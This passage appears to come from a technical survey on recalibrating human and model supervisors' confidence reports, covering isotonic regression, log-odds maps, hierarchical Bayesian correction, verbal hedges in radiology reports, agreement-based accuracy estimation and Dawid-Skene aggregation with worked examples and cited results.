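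The system can also work without groups by sorting individual items by report, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, and pooling in the same way. If the answers to five sorted items are no, yes, no, yes, yes, the resulting probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method's main weakness is that it relies too heavily on small samples at the ends of the scale. Here it assigns a probability of 1 to the two highest reports after only five items, and a single later item at that level whose answer is no would produce an infinite log loss.

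If yes answers consistently became less frequent as a supervisor's reports rose, isotonic regression would put all the items in one group and assign each the overall share of yes answers, in effect ignoring the supervisor. The log-odds map could do better because a negative *c* reverses the order of the reports.

### What the right order is worth

Ushio and colleagues proved that isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities well enough to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. In their set-up, each item has one report and one hard label, which is yes with the item's true probability, *η*. They assume that each report is *f*(*η*), where *f* is an increasing function that need not be known, so an item with a higher true probability always gets a higher report.

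They recalibrate the reports with isotonic regression and then average the probability of the less likely answer. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the result differs from the true Bayes error by no more than

*C* × (*n*^(−1/3) + √(ln(1/*δ*)/*n*))

where *n* is the number of items and *C* is a constant. The bound goes to zero as *n* grows, so the estimate is consistent. It does so slowly, because halving the first term takes eight times as many items.

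Calibration alone would not be enough to recover the true probabilities. In an example from Ushio and colleagues, labels that are all 50% are perfectly calibrated, but the Bayes error estimated from them is 50% when the true Bayes error is zero. The assumption about order excludes such labels, because items with a higher true probability must have higher reports. It also means that items with the same report have the same true probability, so the frequency of positives among them is the probability of each item, and the grouping loss described earlier is zero.

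This assumption allows any amount of overconfidence, but it is demanding because the supervisor must rank all the items correctly by probability.

Ushio and colleagues also allow for random noise. If the report is *f*(*η*) plus a zero-mean error with standard deviation at most *σ*, the bound gains a term proportional to *σ*, which doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. This version also requires *f* to have some minimum slope everywhere. If the slope is small, items with quite different probabilities get almost the same report, and a little noise is enough to mix them up.

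Overconfident supervisors break that condition. A supervisor with *c* = 2.68 reports 99.05% for an item with a true probability of 85%, and 99.96% for an item at 95%. If the supervisor rounds to whole percentages, items at 95% and 97% both get 100%. Underconfident reports are easier to undo because they compress the middle of the scale less than overconfident reports compress the ends. In simulations with similarly overconfident reports (*c* = 2.5), isotonic regression still stayed close to the right answer, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

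In September 2026, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama extended their method to two measures that are more useful when one answer is rare. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* estimates the best achievable balanced error rate, which averages the error rates on yes items and no items, and the best achievable AUC. They again assume an order-preserving distortion, possibly with noise and a minimum slope. The bounds have the same form as before, but they get worse as the rarer answer gets rarer.

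They tested this on 10,000 simulated items, 20% of which had the answer yes. The best achievable balanced error rate on these items is 7.9%, and the best AUC is 0.977. They distorted the true probabilities to create underconfident or overconfident reports. Estimates from the recalibrated reports were close to the true values, but estimates from the raw reports missed by about ten times the width of the confidence intervals.

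The same paper tests how well the method works when added noise puts some pairs of items in the wrong order. With up to 2.44% of pairs reversed, the confidence intervals still contained the true values. At 4.85% and above, none of them did, and the errors grew as more pairs were reversed.

Human supervisors probably reverse far more pairs than that. The invented supervisor from the previous section has perfectly calibrated beliefs but reports the wrong one of three numbers half the time. Among pairs whose true probabilities differ, she puts about 23% in the wrong order. Recalibration would still correctly give the share of her "90%" labels that are right, but it could not recover each item's probability. With plenty of data, the estimated Bayes error would also be too high, because mixing likely items with unlikely ones makes a task look harder than it is.

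### Which map works better in practice?

Nobody knows the true Bayes error (the lowest possible error rate) of a real dataset, so Ushio and colleagues compared the methods with an indirect test called FeeBee. It replaces a known share of the hard labels with coin flips. If the share is 40%, the Bayes error must be at least 20%, and an existing classifier's error rate gives an upper limit. An estimate outside these limits gets a penalty, and the score is the average penalty over many shares.

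The table shows the scores multiplied by 1,000, and lower scores are better. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST contain images, SNLI and AbductiveNLI contain sentences, and the last column covers 32,829 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. For these papers, the "report" is the average reviewer score and the hard label is whether the conference accepted the paper. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the reports without first converting them to log odds. Binning divides the reports into equal-sized groups and uses the share of yes answers in each group as the estimated probability.

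| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SNLI | AbductiveNLI | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| Platt scaling | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 10 bins | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| 100 bins | 3.3 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 0.56 |
| Two-parameter log-odds map | 24.0 | 90.6 | 14.5 | 52.0 | 0.14 |

The log-odds map did badly on everything except the conference papers, probably because of the problem with 100% reports. The soft labels for the images and sentences are averages of many people's hard labels, so they are exactly 0 or 1 when everyone agrees. A few such items can dominate a fit on the log-odds scale, but they have no special influence on Platt scaling, which did well throughout. The conference papers' average reviewer scores seldom reach either end of the scale. Ushio and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but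 it also fits their simulations. A similar three-parameter curve did badly when the simulated reports were averages of hard labels, even though it had the right shape, and did well when they had no such noise.

The log-odds map works better than isotonic regression when data are scarce. On the 2017 conference papers alone, it scored 1.2 and isotonic regression scored 5.1. With all years combined, the two were about equal. It is probably reasonable to use the log-odds map, handling reports of 0% and 100% separately, for a supervisor with tens or hundreds of known answers, and isotonic regression for one with thousands.

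### How many known answers are enough?

Suppose 75% of the labels a supervisor gave with 95% confidence have turned out right. With 25 known answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 88%. With 100 the range is 66% to 83%, and with 400 it is 71% to 79%. A system that fits a separate frequency for each of seven confidence levels needs that many known answers at every level to be similarly precise.

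When a supervisor has a short record, their group's record is also evidence about them. A hierarchical Bayesian model uses that evidence by treating each supervisor's parameters as draws from a distribution that describes the group. The system learns the group's distribution and the individual parameters together. The estimate for a new supervisor starts at the group average and moves towards the value that best fits their own record as that record grows.

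Suppose that "95%" from a typical supervisor in the group means 85%, and that the shrinkage factor 1/*c* averages 0.6 in the group, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The system weights the group and the individual record according to how precise each one is.

| Known answers at 95% | Range from own record | Estimate using the group as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 85% |
| 25 | 55% to 88% | 81% |
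| 100 | 66% to 83% | 78% |
| 400 | 71% to 79% | 76% |

With 25 known answers, the group still counts for about half. If supervisors in the group were more alike, it would count for more.

Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, built a model like this for experts who estimate quantities. Their data came from a study of the risk that space debris poses to crewed spaceflight. Seven experts had estimated how many radar-tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years, giving a median, a 5th percentile and a 95th percentile for each year. For a calibrated expert, the true number should have fallen outside the 5th and 95th percentiles in two or three of those years, but for Expert 3 it did so in 18.

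The model has three multipliers per expert: one moves the median, and the other two stretch the distances from the median to the lower and upper limits. Fitting the model to Expert 3's record alone showed that the medians were about 2.5 times too high. The lower limit was about half as far from the median as it should have been, and the upper limit about an eighth as far. For the following year, Expert 3 gave a median of 712 and limits of 572 and 865. The model changed these to a median of 335 and limits of 2 and 1,490.

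The hierarchical version uses data from all seven experts, so it can also correct the estimates of an expert with no track record. If a new expert from the same population says 400, 450 and 500, the model changes the figures to 38, 417 and 1,202. The median changes little, but the range becomes more than ten times as wide. Clemen and Lichtendahl prefer this version because each expert's data helps to interpret the others.

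The correction for a newcomer assumes that they resemble the other seven experts, a small sample from which to learn about a population. If a system applied it to a well-calibrated supervisor, it would discard most of the information in that supervisor's judgments. This risk falls as the newcomer's own record grows. Clemen and Lichtendahl also address the common objection that recalibration needs a lot of data, replying that 26 known answers per expert were enough to be useful. That seems fair given how badly these experts did, but a milder bias would take more known answers to detect.

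### When confidence comes in words

Supervisors often say "likely" or "possibly" instead of giving a number. People disagree about what these phrases mean, so simply assigning each phrase a probability can misrepresent what a supervisor meant. In a survey of 142 radiologists, 4.9% took "possibly" to mean a chance of 5% or less, and 0.7% took it to mean 75% to 90%.

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, therefore represent each phrase by a distribution over probabilities, fitted to surveys like this one. This lets them distinguish "maybe" from "exactly equal probability", which have about the same average but very different spreads. To draw a calibration curve, they divide each use of a phrase among the probabilities it might mean. If 70% of the distribution for "likely" lay between 60% and 80%, each "likely" would count as 0.7 of an observation in that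 band.

They applied this to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital, with the two scans at most 12 hours apart. The CT report served as the known answer because CT shows more detail. A language model extracted each finding and the phrase attached to it, with 97% accuracy on a hand-checked sample of X-ray reports and 91% on CT reports.

Findings that radiologists called "possible" were present more often than the phrase implied, and findings they called "likely" were present less often. Wang and colleagues describe this as underconfidence at the low end and overconfidence at the high end. Both are overconfidence in the sense that the reports are too extreme, and a log-odds map with *c* above 1 would produce the same pattern. Calibration also differed between individual radiologists and between conditions. As a group, the radiologists tended to understate the chance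 of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and to overstate the chance of infection.

A numerical correction, such as multiplying log odds by 0.4, would not help a radiologist, so Wang and colleagues looked for a map from phrases to phrases. For each pair of phrases, they calculated how much the calibration error would change if one replaced the other. They then used a method called optimal transport to find the replacements that reduce the error most, with a penalty for moving too far from how often radiologists currently use each phrase. The output is advice such as "replace 30% of your uses of 'likely' with 'maybe'". For edema, the build-up of fluid, the advice was to use "may" in place of "present" and "likely". Following the advice improved calibration on reports that the researchers had held back.

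A map that turned every "present" into "maybe" might improve calibration while making the reports much less informative, and Wang and colleagues warn against using it that way. They also did not test whether radiologists would accept the advice or be able to follow it.

They also tried the method on language models from 2024, using 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The models stated their confidence either as a number or by choosing one of 12 phrases. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

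| Model and questions | Number, uncorrected | Phrase, uncorrected | Phrase, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, science | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, science | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, science | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, misconceptions | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, misconceptions | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, misconceptions | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

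The phrase map greatly improved calibration where the models were badly calibrated, but did not help where they were already well calibrated. Platt scaling and binning, applied to the average meaning of each phrase, did about as well, but the phrase map has the advantage that its output is still a phrase. A separate comparison suggests that the meaning of a phrase depends on who uses it. Models were better calibrated with phrases and meanings proposed by GPT-4o than with those from a survey of 123 people, although the two lists of phrases also differed.

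A learning system that only needs probabilities can treat "likely" as an arbitrary code and count how often findings with that code are present, which is simpler and requires no survey. Counting works less well for rare phrases, but ranking them by certainty may be enough. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, argue that experts' ratings of single phrases are too inconsistent to use. They collected 42 common hedging phrases from chest X-ray reports and had four language models judge which sentence sounded more certain in each of thousands of pairs. The resulting ranking agreed with six doctors on an average of 78% of the pairs they judged.

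Comparing whole sentences also takes context into account. For instance, "probably pneumonia given patient history" is a stronger statement than "probably pneumonia". Rabaey and colleagues then convert the ranking into probabilities with a curve that radiologists anchored at both ends, so these probabilities measure how certain a sentence sounds, not how often it is right. But isotonic regression needs only a ranking, so combining one like this with CT results as known answers would be a natural way to recalibrate phrases that are too rare to count individually.

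### When the map no longer fits

A calibration map describes a supervisor's past labels on a particular mix of items. If a supervisor's "95%" is right 90% of the time on one topic and 60% on another, and the two are equally common, the pooled map gives 75%. That figure looks calibrated while the mix stays the same, but it is wrong for every item. If the next batch covers only the second topic, the system will be overconfident by 15 percentage points. The radiologists' results for atelectasis and infection show that this happens in practice.

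Separate maps for each topic solve the problem if there are enough known answers, and a hierarchical model can share information between topics as it does between people. A more flexible option is to let the bias change gradually, as Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020) do for experts who estimate a quantity in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*. Their model lets each expert's bias vary with the true value. No method can correct distortions that depend on the item in arbitrary ways, and Ushio and colleagues list these as a limitation of their approach.

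Maps also go out of date. In the word-pair experiment described earlier, feedback roughly halved people's calibration error, so a system still using the map from the first session would have overcorrected their judgements in the last. Supervisors may also react to the correction. If they learn that the system treats 95% as 75%, they may start saying 99%. Clemen and Lichtendahl quote the statistician Leonard Savage's warning that an expert who suspects you of adjusting their judgements may put you both on "the escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong counterargument, but believe most experts would prefer to be calibrated.

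The known answers may be wrong. If 5% of them are wrong at random, a supervisor whose "95%" labels are right 95% of the time will appear to be right only 90.5% of the time, and so will look overconfident. A CT report is another radiologist's opinion, so some of the apparent errors in the Boston data may be mistakes in the CT reports.

A more common problem is that the items with known answers are not typical. Answers are often known because the item was easy, and people tend to be well calibrated or underconfident on easy items. Suppose a supervisor's "95%" is right 95% of the time on easy items and 65% of the time on hard ones. A map fitted only to easy items will leave the reports unchanged. On the hard items, its expected log loss is then 1.08, compared with 0.65 for a correct map and 0.69 for always reporting 50%. With more known answers of the same kind, the system would assign a higher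 probability to no correction being needed.

The selection can also have the opposite effect. The Boston hospital had records for about 70,000 patients, and only a small minority had both an X-ray and a CT scan within 12 hours. Doctors presumably order a CT scan so soon after an X-ray mostly when the X-ray was unclear or the patient was very ill, so a map from those pairs may overcorrect reports on routine X-rays. The most reliable remedy is to choose items at random from those the supervisor labels and establish their answers, including those that are hard to settle.

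## Can they be recovered when no answers are known?

Sometimes no known answers are available, because checking each item would cost too much or because the supervisors are already the best experts available. The system then has only the reports, and one supervisor's reports are not enough to determine how often that supervisor is right. Suppose a supervisor says "95% yes" to 500 items and "95% no" to another 500, and half of the items really are yes. Someone who was right 95% of the time could have produced those totals, but so could someone who was right 75% of the time or someone tossing a coin. Collecting more reports from the same supervisor would not distinguish these cases.

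Having a model's predictions for the same items isn't enough to recover the true probabilities either. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give an example in which a supervisor says yes to 35% of the items that a model scores near 0 and 65% of those it scores near 1. The supervisor may be mislabeling 20% of items, with true yes rates of 25% and 75% in the two groups, or mislabeling 10%, with true rates of 31% and 69%. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but the model's calibration error is 12.5 percentage points under the first and 15.6 under the second.

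### What agreement reveals

If several supervisors label the same items, the system can also measure how often they agree. Suppose that yes and no are equally common and that each supervisor is equally accurate on both. Two supervisors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are conditionally independent, this happens with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their accuracies. The formula is simpler on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1. Let *a* = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each supervisor, and rescale the agreement rate in the same way to get *m*. The formula then becomes

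*m*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂

Two supervisors provide one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. If they agree on 62% of items, *m*₁₂ is 0.24. Both could be right 74.5% of the time, or one could be right 65% of the time and the other 90%. A third supervisor adds one unknown but two equations, *m*₁₃ = *a*₁*a*₃ and *m*₂₃ = *a*₂*a*₃. Multiplying *m*₁₂ by *m*₁₃ and dividing by *m*₂₃ leaves *a*₁², so

*a*₁ = √(*m*₁₂*m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃)

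Suppose the first two supervisors agree on 62.5% of items, and the third agrees with each of them on 55%. The rescaled rates are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, so *a*₁ is 0.5 and the first supervisor's accuracy is 75%. The same calculation gives 75% for the second and 60% for the third. It does not use stated confidence, so the system can recover these accuracies even if all three supervisors always say "95%".

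The method also works for supervisors who use several levels of confidence. Once the second supervisor's accuracy is known to be 75%, the system can use that supervisor's labels as an unreliable answer key for the first. Suppose the first supervisor says "99%" for half of the items and "80%" for the rest, and the second supervisor agrees with 70% of the "99%" labels and 55% of the "80%" labels. If a fraction *q* of the labels at some level are right, the second supervisor should agree with 0.75*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*) of them. Solving for *q* shows that 90% of the "99%" labels and 60% of the "80%" labels are right, which gives two points on the first supervisor's calibration map.

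Agreement is less informative than known answers. With 1,000 shared items, the 75% estimate for the first supervisor would typically be off by about five percentage points, and about 70 known answers would give the same precision. This is mainly because the third supervisor is so close to guessing that small errors in the two 55% agreement rates change the estimate a lot.

The equations have a second solution, because supervisors who were right 25%, 25% and 40% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as these three do. To choose between the solutions, the system has to assume that supervisors are mostly better than chance, though Hanada and Futami point out that it strictly only needs to know this about one of them.

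### When errors are not independent

Conditional independence is a much stronger assumption. Suppose the first two supervisors are still right 75% of the time, but the second now copies every answer from the first. They agree on 100% of items, and the third supervisor still agrees with each of them on 55%. The formula gives *a*₁ = √(1 × 0.10 / 0.10) = 1, so the first two supervisors appear to be 100% accurate. The third supervisor's estimated accuracy drops from 60% to 55%. Even if the second supervisor copies only half of the answers, the estimate for the first two rises to about 90%.

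With three supervisors, the system can't detect the copying, because solving for the three unknowns uses all three agreement rates. Four supervisors provide six agreement rates for only four unknowns, which makes a check possible. If their errors are independent, *m*₁₂*m*₃₄ must equal *m*₁₃*m*₂₄, because both are the product of all four *a* values. For four supervisors who are each right 75% of the time, both products are 0.0625. If the first two copy each other, the first product rises to 0.25 while the second stays at 0.0625.

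Supervisors' errors can also be correlated when nobody copies anyone. If three supervisors are each right 95% of the time on easy items and 55% on hard ones, and half of the items are easy, each has an accuracy of 75%. But they are all more likely to be wrong on the hard items, so they agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the formula overestimates their accuracy as 82%. One remedy is to estimate the difficulty of each item as well. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a model called GLAD, in which the probability of a correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−*αβ*)), where *α* is the supervisor's ability and *β* is how easy the item is.

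Language models that label data are especially likely to make the same mistakes. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that these models share training data and design features, and cites a finding that correlated errors can change which label is best. For example, suppose five labelers are each right 70% of the time, and three say yes while two say no. If all five are independent, the probability that the answer is yes is 70%. If the three yes labels really come from one source, it drops to 30%.

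### The Dawid-Skene model

The agreement formula assumes that supervisors are equally accurate on yes and no items, but many are not, and many tasks have more than two possible answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a more general model for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Each supervisor has a table with the probability that they give each label for each true answer. For example, a doctor might correctly label 80% of pneumonia cases and call the other 20% normal. The model also estimates how common each answer is. It still assumes conditional independence.

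If the system had the true answers, it could estimate these tables by counting. If it had the tables, it could estimate the answers with Bayes' rule. The expectation-maximization algorithm, or EM, starts with neither and alternates between the two:

1. Make a first guess at every answer, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as if they were known answers and estimate each supervisor's table. An item with an 80% probability of yes counts as 0.8 of a yes item and 0.2 of a no item.
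3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer to each item. The probability of answer *k* is proportional to *π*ₖ × *θ*₁ₖ × *θ*₂ₖ × …, where *π*ₖ is the estimated share of items with that answer, and *θ*₁ₖ is the probability that supervisor 1 would give the label they gave if *k* were true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The table covers the three independent supervisors from the agreement example, assuming many items. For simplicity, each supervisor has the same accuracy for both answers. The last three columns show the estimated probability that the majority is right.

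| Round | Accuracy of first two | Accuracy of third | All three agree | Third dissents | First or second dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 74% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| 2 | 77% | 67% | 96% | 85% | 67% |
| 3 | 76% | 64% | 95% | 85% | 64% |
| 4 | 75% | 62% | 94% | 85% | 62% |
| Correct values | 75% | 60% | 93% | 86% | 60% |

The first estimates are too high because each supervisor's own vote helps decide the majority. Later rounds remove this bias. The final probabilities also depend on which supervisors disagree. When the first two contradict each other, their votes cancel out and only the third supervisor's 60% is left. When all three say "95% yes", taking those labels at face value gives odds of 6,859 to 1, but the correct odds are 13.5 to 1.

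Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure", but it can settle on a local optimum, so the starting guess matters. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves how quickly a modified version of EM approaches the right labels and shows that this version also estimates the workers' abilities accurately.

The model needs a lot of data when there are many possible answers. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), each supervisor's table has *L*(*L* − 1) free parameters for *L* answers, which is two for a yes/no task and 90 for a ten-category task. The simplified version in the example has only one parameter per supervisor.

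### Adding confidence reports

The Dawid-Skene model uses only hard labels. *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores* (Oyama, Baba and colleagues, 2013) extends it to workers who also report high or low confidence. For yes/no questions, the extended model adds four parameters per worker, which are the probabilities of reporting high confidence for each combination of true answer and worker's answer. EM estimates these together with the error rates, using the same kind of fractional counting.

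Suppose two workers are both right 75% of the time. The first reports high confidence on 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, so their high-confidence answers are right 76% of the time. The second reports high confidence on 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so their high-confidence answers are right 92% of the time and their low-confidence answers only 43%. The model can infer that the first worker's confidence is nearly useless and the second's is very useful.

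Oyama and colleagues tested this on 100 workers who each identified the birds in ten photographs, choosing between two species and rating their confidence from 0 to 100. The workers' average confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.455, and many were clearly overconfident or underconfident. With labels from 50 workers, all the methods, including a simple majority vote, did equally well. With five or ten workers, the models that used confidence were more accurate than the majority vote and the standard Dawid-Skene model. With only five, the version with separate confidence parameters for each worker did much better than the others.

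In a second experiment, 42 workers answered 120 general-knowledge questions. With five answers per question, the best model was a simpler one that used the same confidence parameters for all workers. Oyama and colleagues suggest that this was because average confidence varied less between workers than in the bird experiment. Separate parameters for each worker also require more data. The experiments don't show whether the resulting probabilities were calibrated, because the researchers measured only accuracy. They also split each worker's confidence scores at that worker's own median before fitting the models, so someone who always said 90 to 100 would look the same as someone who always said 40 to 60.

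Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, use a more direct method that treats agreement as a proxy for reliability. They convert each confidence score to a probability, then adjust it according to how often the person's labels match those of others. If too few labels overlap to estimate this, they leave the confidence unchanged. They then average the adjusted soft labels for each item and train a classifier on the result.

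They tried this on two datasets: 3,221 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, sorted into four stances, and 1,480 articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation, sorted into ten topics. In the table, F1 measures classification performance out of 100, and lower calibration error is better. For the tweets, the labels with confidence also include some people's second choices.

| Training labels | Tweets: F1 | Tweets: calibration error | Articles: F1 | Articles: calibration error |
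|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | 71.7 | 0.162 | 19.6 | – |
| Soft labels without confidence | 71.0 | 0.171 | 68.2 | 0.160 |
| Soft labels with confidence | 74.5 | 0.106 | 71.1 | 0.096 |
| With confidence, adjusted for agreement | 75.2 | 0.099 | 70.4 | 0.118 |

Confidence scores helped on both datasets, but adjusting them for agreement helped only slightly on the tweets and made results worse on the articles. Wu and colleagues think the articles had too little overlap between annotators to estimate anyone's reliability. The Dawid-Skene model failed completely on the articles, and they attribute this to the number of categories and the small number of articles. Results also varied a lot between different splits of the data, so the small improvement on the tweets may be due to chance.

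Raw agreement is also a biased estimate of accuracy. In the agreement example, the first supervisor is right 75% of the time but matches the other two on only 62.5% and 55% of items, because the other two also make mistakes. When supervisors share mistakes, agreement overstates accuracy instead, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to poor annotators who agree with each other.

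### How many supervisors are enough?

According to Hanada and Futami, a system can recover supervisors' error rates on yes/no items if there are three or more supervisors and all of them are informative. One supervisor is not enough, and neither are two if the system has only their labels. These results assume that errors are conditionally independent, that error rates depend only on the true answer, and that at least one supervisor is known to be better than chance.

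Two supervisors can be enough if the system can split the items into two groups that differ in how often the true answer is yes. A classifier can do this by separating high-scoring items from low-scoring ones, even if its scores aren't calibrated. Suppose the first supervisor says yes 24 percentage points more often in the high-scoring group than in the low-scoring one, and the second says yes 16 points more often. The first supervisor's labels must then be 1.5 times as sensitive to the truth as the second's. The rest of the information comes from how often both supervisors say yes to the same item within each group. In total there are six observed rates and six unknowns (two error rates for each supervisor and the share of items in each group whose true answer is yes), and Hanada and Futami prove that the solution is unique.

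This method becomes unstable if the two groups have similar shares of yes answers. It also uses all the available information, leaving none to test its assumptions. Three supervisors with separate error rates for yes and no have the same problem, because their labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

Once the system has the error rates, it can correct the labels without identifying which ones are wrong. If a supervisor says yes to 80% of true yes items and 20% of true no items, the system replaces each yes with 1.33 and each no with −0.33. These values average to 1 over the true yes items and 0 over the true no items, although they are not probabilities themselves. The system can then use the corrected values to measure and improve a model's calibration.

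Hanada and Futami tested the correction on four public datasets, using two to four simulated supervisors who made independent errors. They recalibrated a range of classifiers by grouping similar predictions, using either the average of the supervisors' labels or the corrected labels. The table shows calibration error against the original labels, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Before recalibration | Using average labels | Using corrected labels |
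|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.6 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Credit default | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Mortgages | 6.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Medical spending | 10.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

Recalibrating to the supervisors' average labels made three of the four worse, while the corrected labels greatly reduced the error for all four. The simulated supervisors satisfied the assumptions, which favoured the correction. However, the correction also helped on a task of telling animals from vehicles, which used real labels from three people per image and where independence was doubtful. Fitting a model to the average labels in that task reduced its calibration error from 2.8 to 0.5 percentage points when measured against average labels, but worsened its calibration against the reference labels. Using the corrected labels did the opposite, raising the error against average labels to 4.3 points and improving calibration against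 the reference labels.

### A test with 376 people

*Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of these ideas on confidence reports. In the study, 376 people in the United States each judged all 1,200 general-knowledge claims, such as "The first handheld digital calculator was manufactured in the 1960s." Half of the claims were true. Participants had 20 seconds per claim to click on a scale from 0% to 100%, under one of seven feedback and reward conditions. They completed the task over six sessions, producing 451,200 ratings. The researchers had paid 504 people but kept data only from those who finished.

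The researchers then compared ways of combining the ratings. An answer counted as correct if the combined probability was on the right side of 50%.

| Method | Known answers used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 0 | about 62% |
| Majority vote, 10 or more ratings per claim | 0 | nearly 70% |
| Average probability, 100 ratings | 0 | about 75% |
| Average log odds, 50 or more ratings | 0 | about 77% |
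| Average log odds after recalibrating each person, 50 or more ratings | 600 | about 82% |
| Unsupervised model of each person, 50 or more ratings | 0 | about 83% |

Averages beat the majority vote because they give confident people more influence. Averaging log odds gives even more influence to ratings near 0% and 100%. These extreme ratings evidently still carried useful information, even though the participants were overconfident overall.

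Stinson and colleagues recalibrated each person by fitting the two-parameter log-odds map to their ratings of 600 claims with known answers, then tested the result on the other 600. A single map for the whole group did not improve on the plain log-odds average, probably because dividing everyone's log odds by the same factor doesn't change which side of 50% the average falls on. A group map can change that only by correcting the group's shared bias towards true or false. Separate maps give less weight to people whose confidence has little relation to their accuracy. In another test, on people whose ratings hadn't been used to fit the map, a group map did improve on the plain average.

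The unsupervised model extends Dawid-Skene to probability ratings. It divides the scale into five equal ranges and estimates how often each person uses each range for true claims and for false ones. EM alternates between estimating these frequencies and using them, through Bayes' rule, to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The model does not assume that a calibration map has any particular shape, or that a person's higher ratings mean higher probabilities.

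With no known answers, this model was about as accurate as recalibrating each person using 600 known answers. The difference between 82% and 83% was not statistically significant. The model also did significantly better than a standard Dawid-Skene model that used only whether each rating was above or below 50%, so the confidence reports were useful even though people were miscalibrated.

EM needs several ratings from each person to learn their habits. For cases with only one rating per person, Stinson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on claims with known answers. Its inputs are the average rating for a claim and four numbers describing the spread and shape of the ratings. The regression also reached about 83%, but it needed at least 100 known answers and many ratings per claim. With 25 or fewer ratings per claim, it was no longer significantly better than simpler methods.

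### Accurate answers with the wrong confidence

The unsupervised model was accurate, but its probabilities were overconfident. It multiplies the odds from different people as if their evidence were independent, but many of them have read the same things. If 50 people each give odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of a claim, the model calculates odds of more than 600 million to 1. If their shared sources make them equivalent to only five independent opinions, the correct odds are about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. Both calculations favour the same answer, so this error affects calibration much more than accuracy.

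People's errors were strongly correlated. If 100 people were each right 62% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 99% of the time, but the actual majority vote was right only about 70% of the time.

Averaging the log odds has the opposite problem. An average never becomes more extreme as more people agree, which would be appropriate only if they all had the same evidence. Stinson and colleagues found that these averages were underconfident, even after recalibrating each person. The right answer is somewhere in between, depending on how much evidence people share. Estimating that overlap for every pair of people would take far more data than most projects have.

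Stinson and colleagues instead applied the two-parameter log-odds map a second time, to the group's combined answers. This corrected the miscalibration well on 950 claims not used for fitting. The step used 50 known answers according to the main text but 100 according to the figure captions, and only 100 makes the sets of claims add up to 1,200. A small set of known answers is enough because the system has to estimate only two numbers for the whole group, not two for each person.

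A project that can get only a few known answers could also use them to find the most accurate supervisors and drop the rest. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that, for panels of language models judging other models' outputs, using the known answers to calibrate the whole panel usually worked better than keeping only the most accurate judges. Known answers can also be given directly to EM, which keeps them fixed while estimating the rest.

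### Errors that everyone shares

Adding supervisors doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Baba (2018), in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing*, explains that most aggregation methods treat people who side with the majority as reliable, so these methods often fail when the majority is wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a common measure of disagreement is zero for any unanimous panel, whether it is right or wrong. The tests that Wu and colleagues ran can also miss shared mistakes, because their test sets consist mostly of items on which confident people agreed.

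A minority of experts can sometimes be found if everyone else is guessing. Baba describes a method that takes votes on sets of questions instead of single ones. Two people guessing at yes/no questions will agree on any one of them half the time, but give the same answers to a set of five only one time in 32. Experts will usually give the same set of answers, so they can win the vote even when guessers outnumber them. This doesn't work if the majority shares a false belief, because those people will also agree on whole sets of questions.

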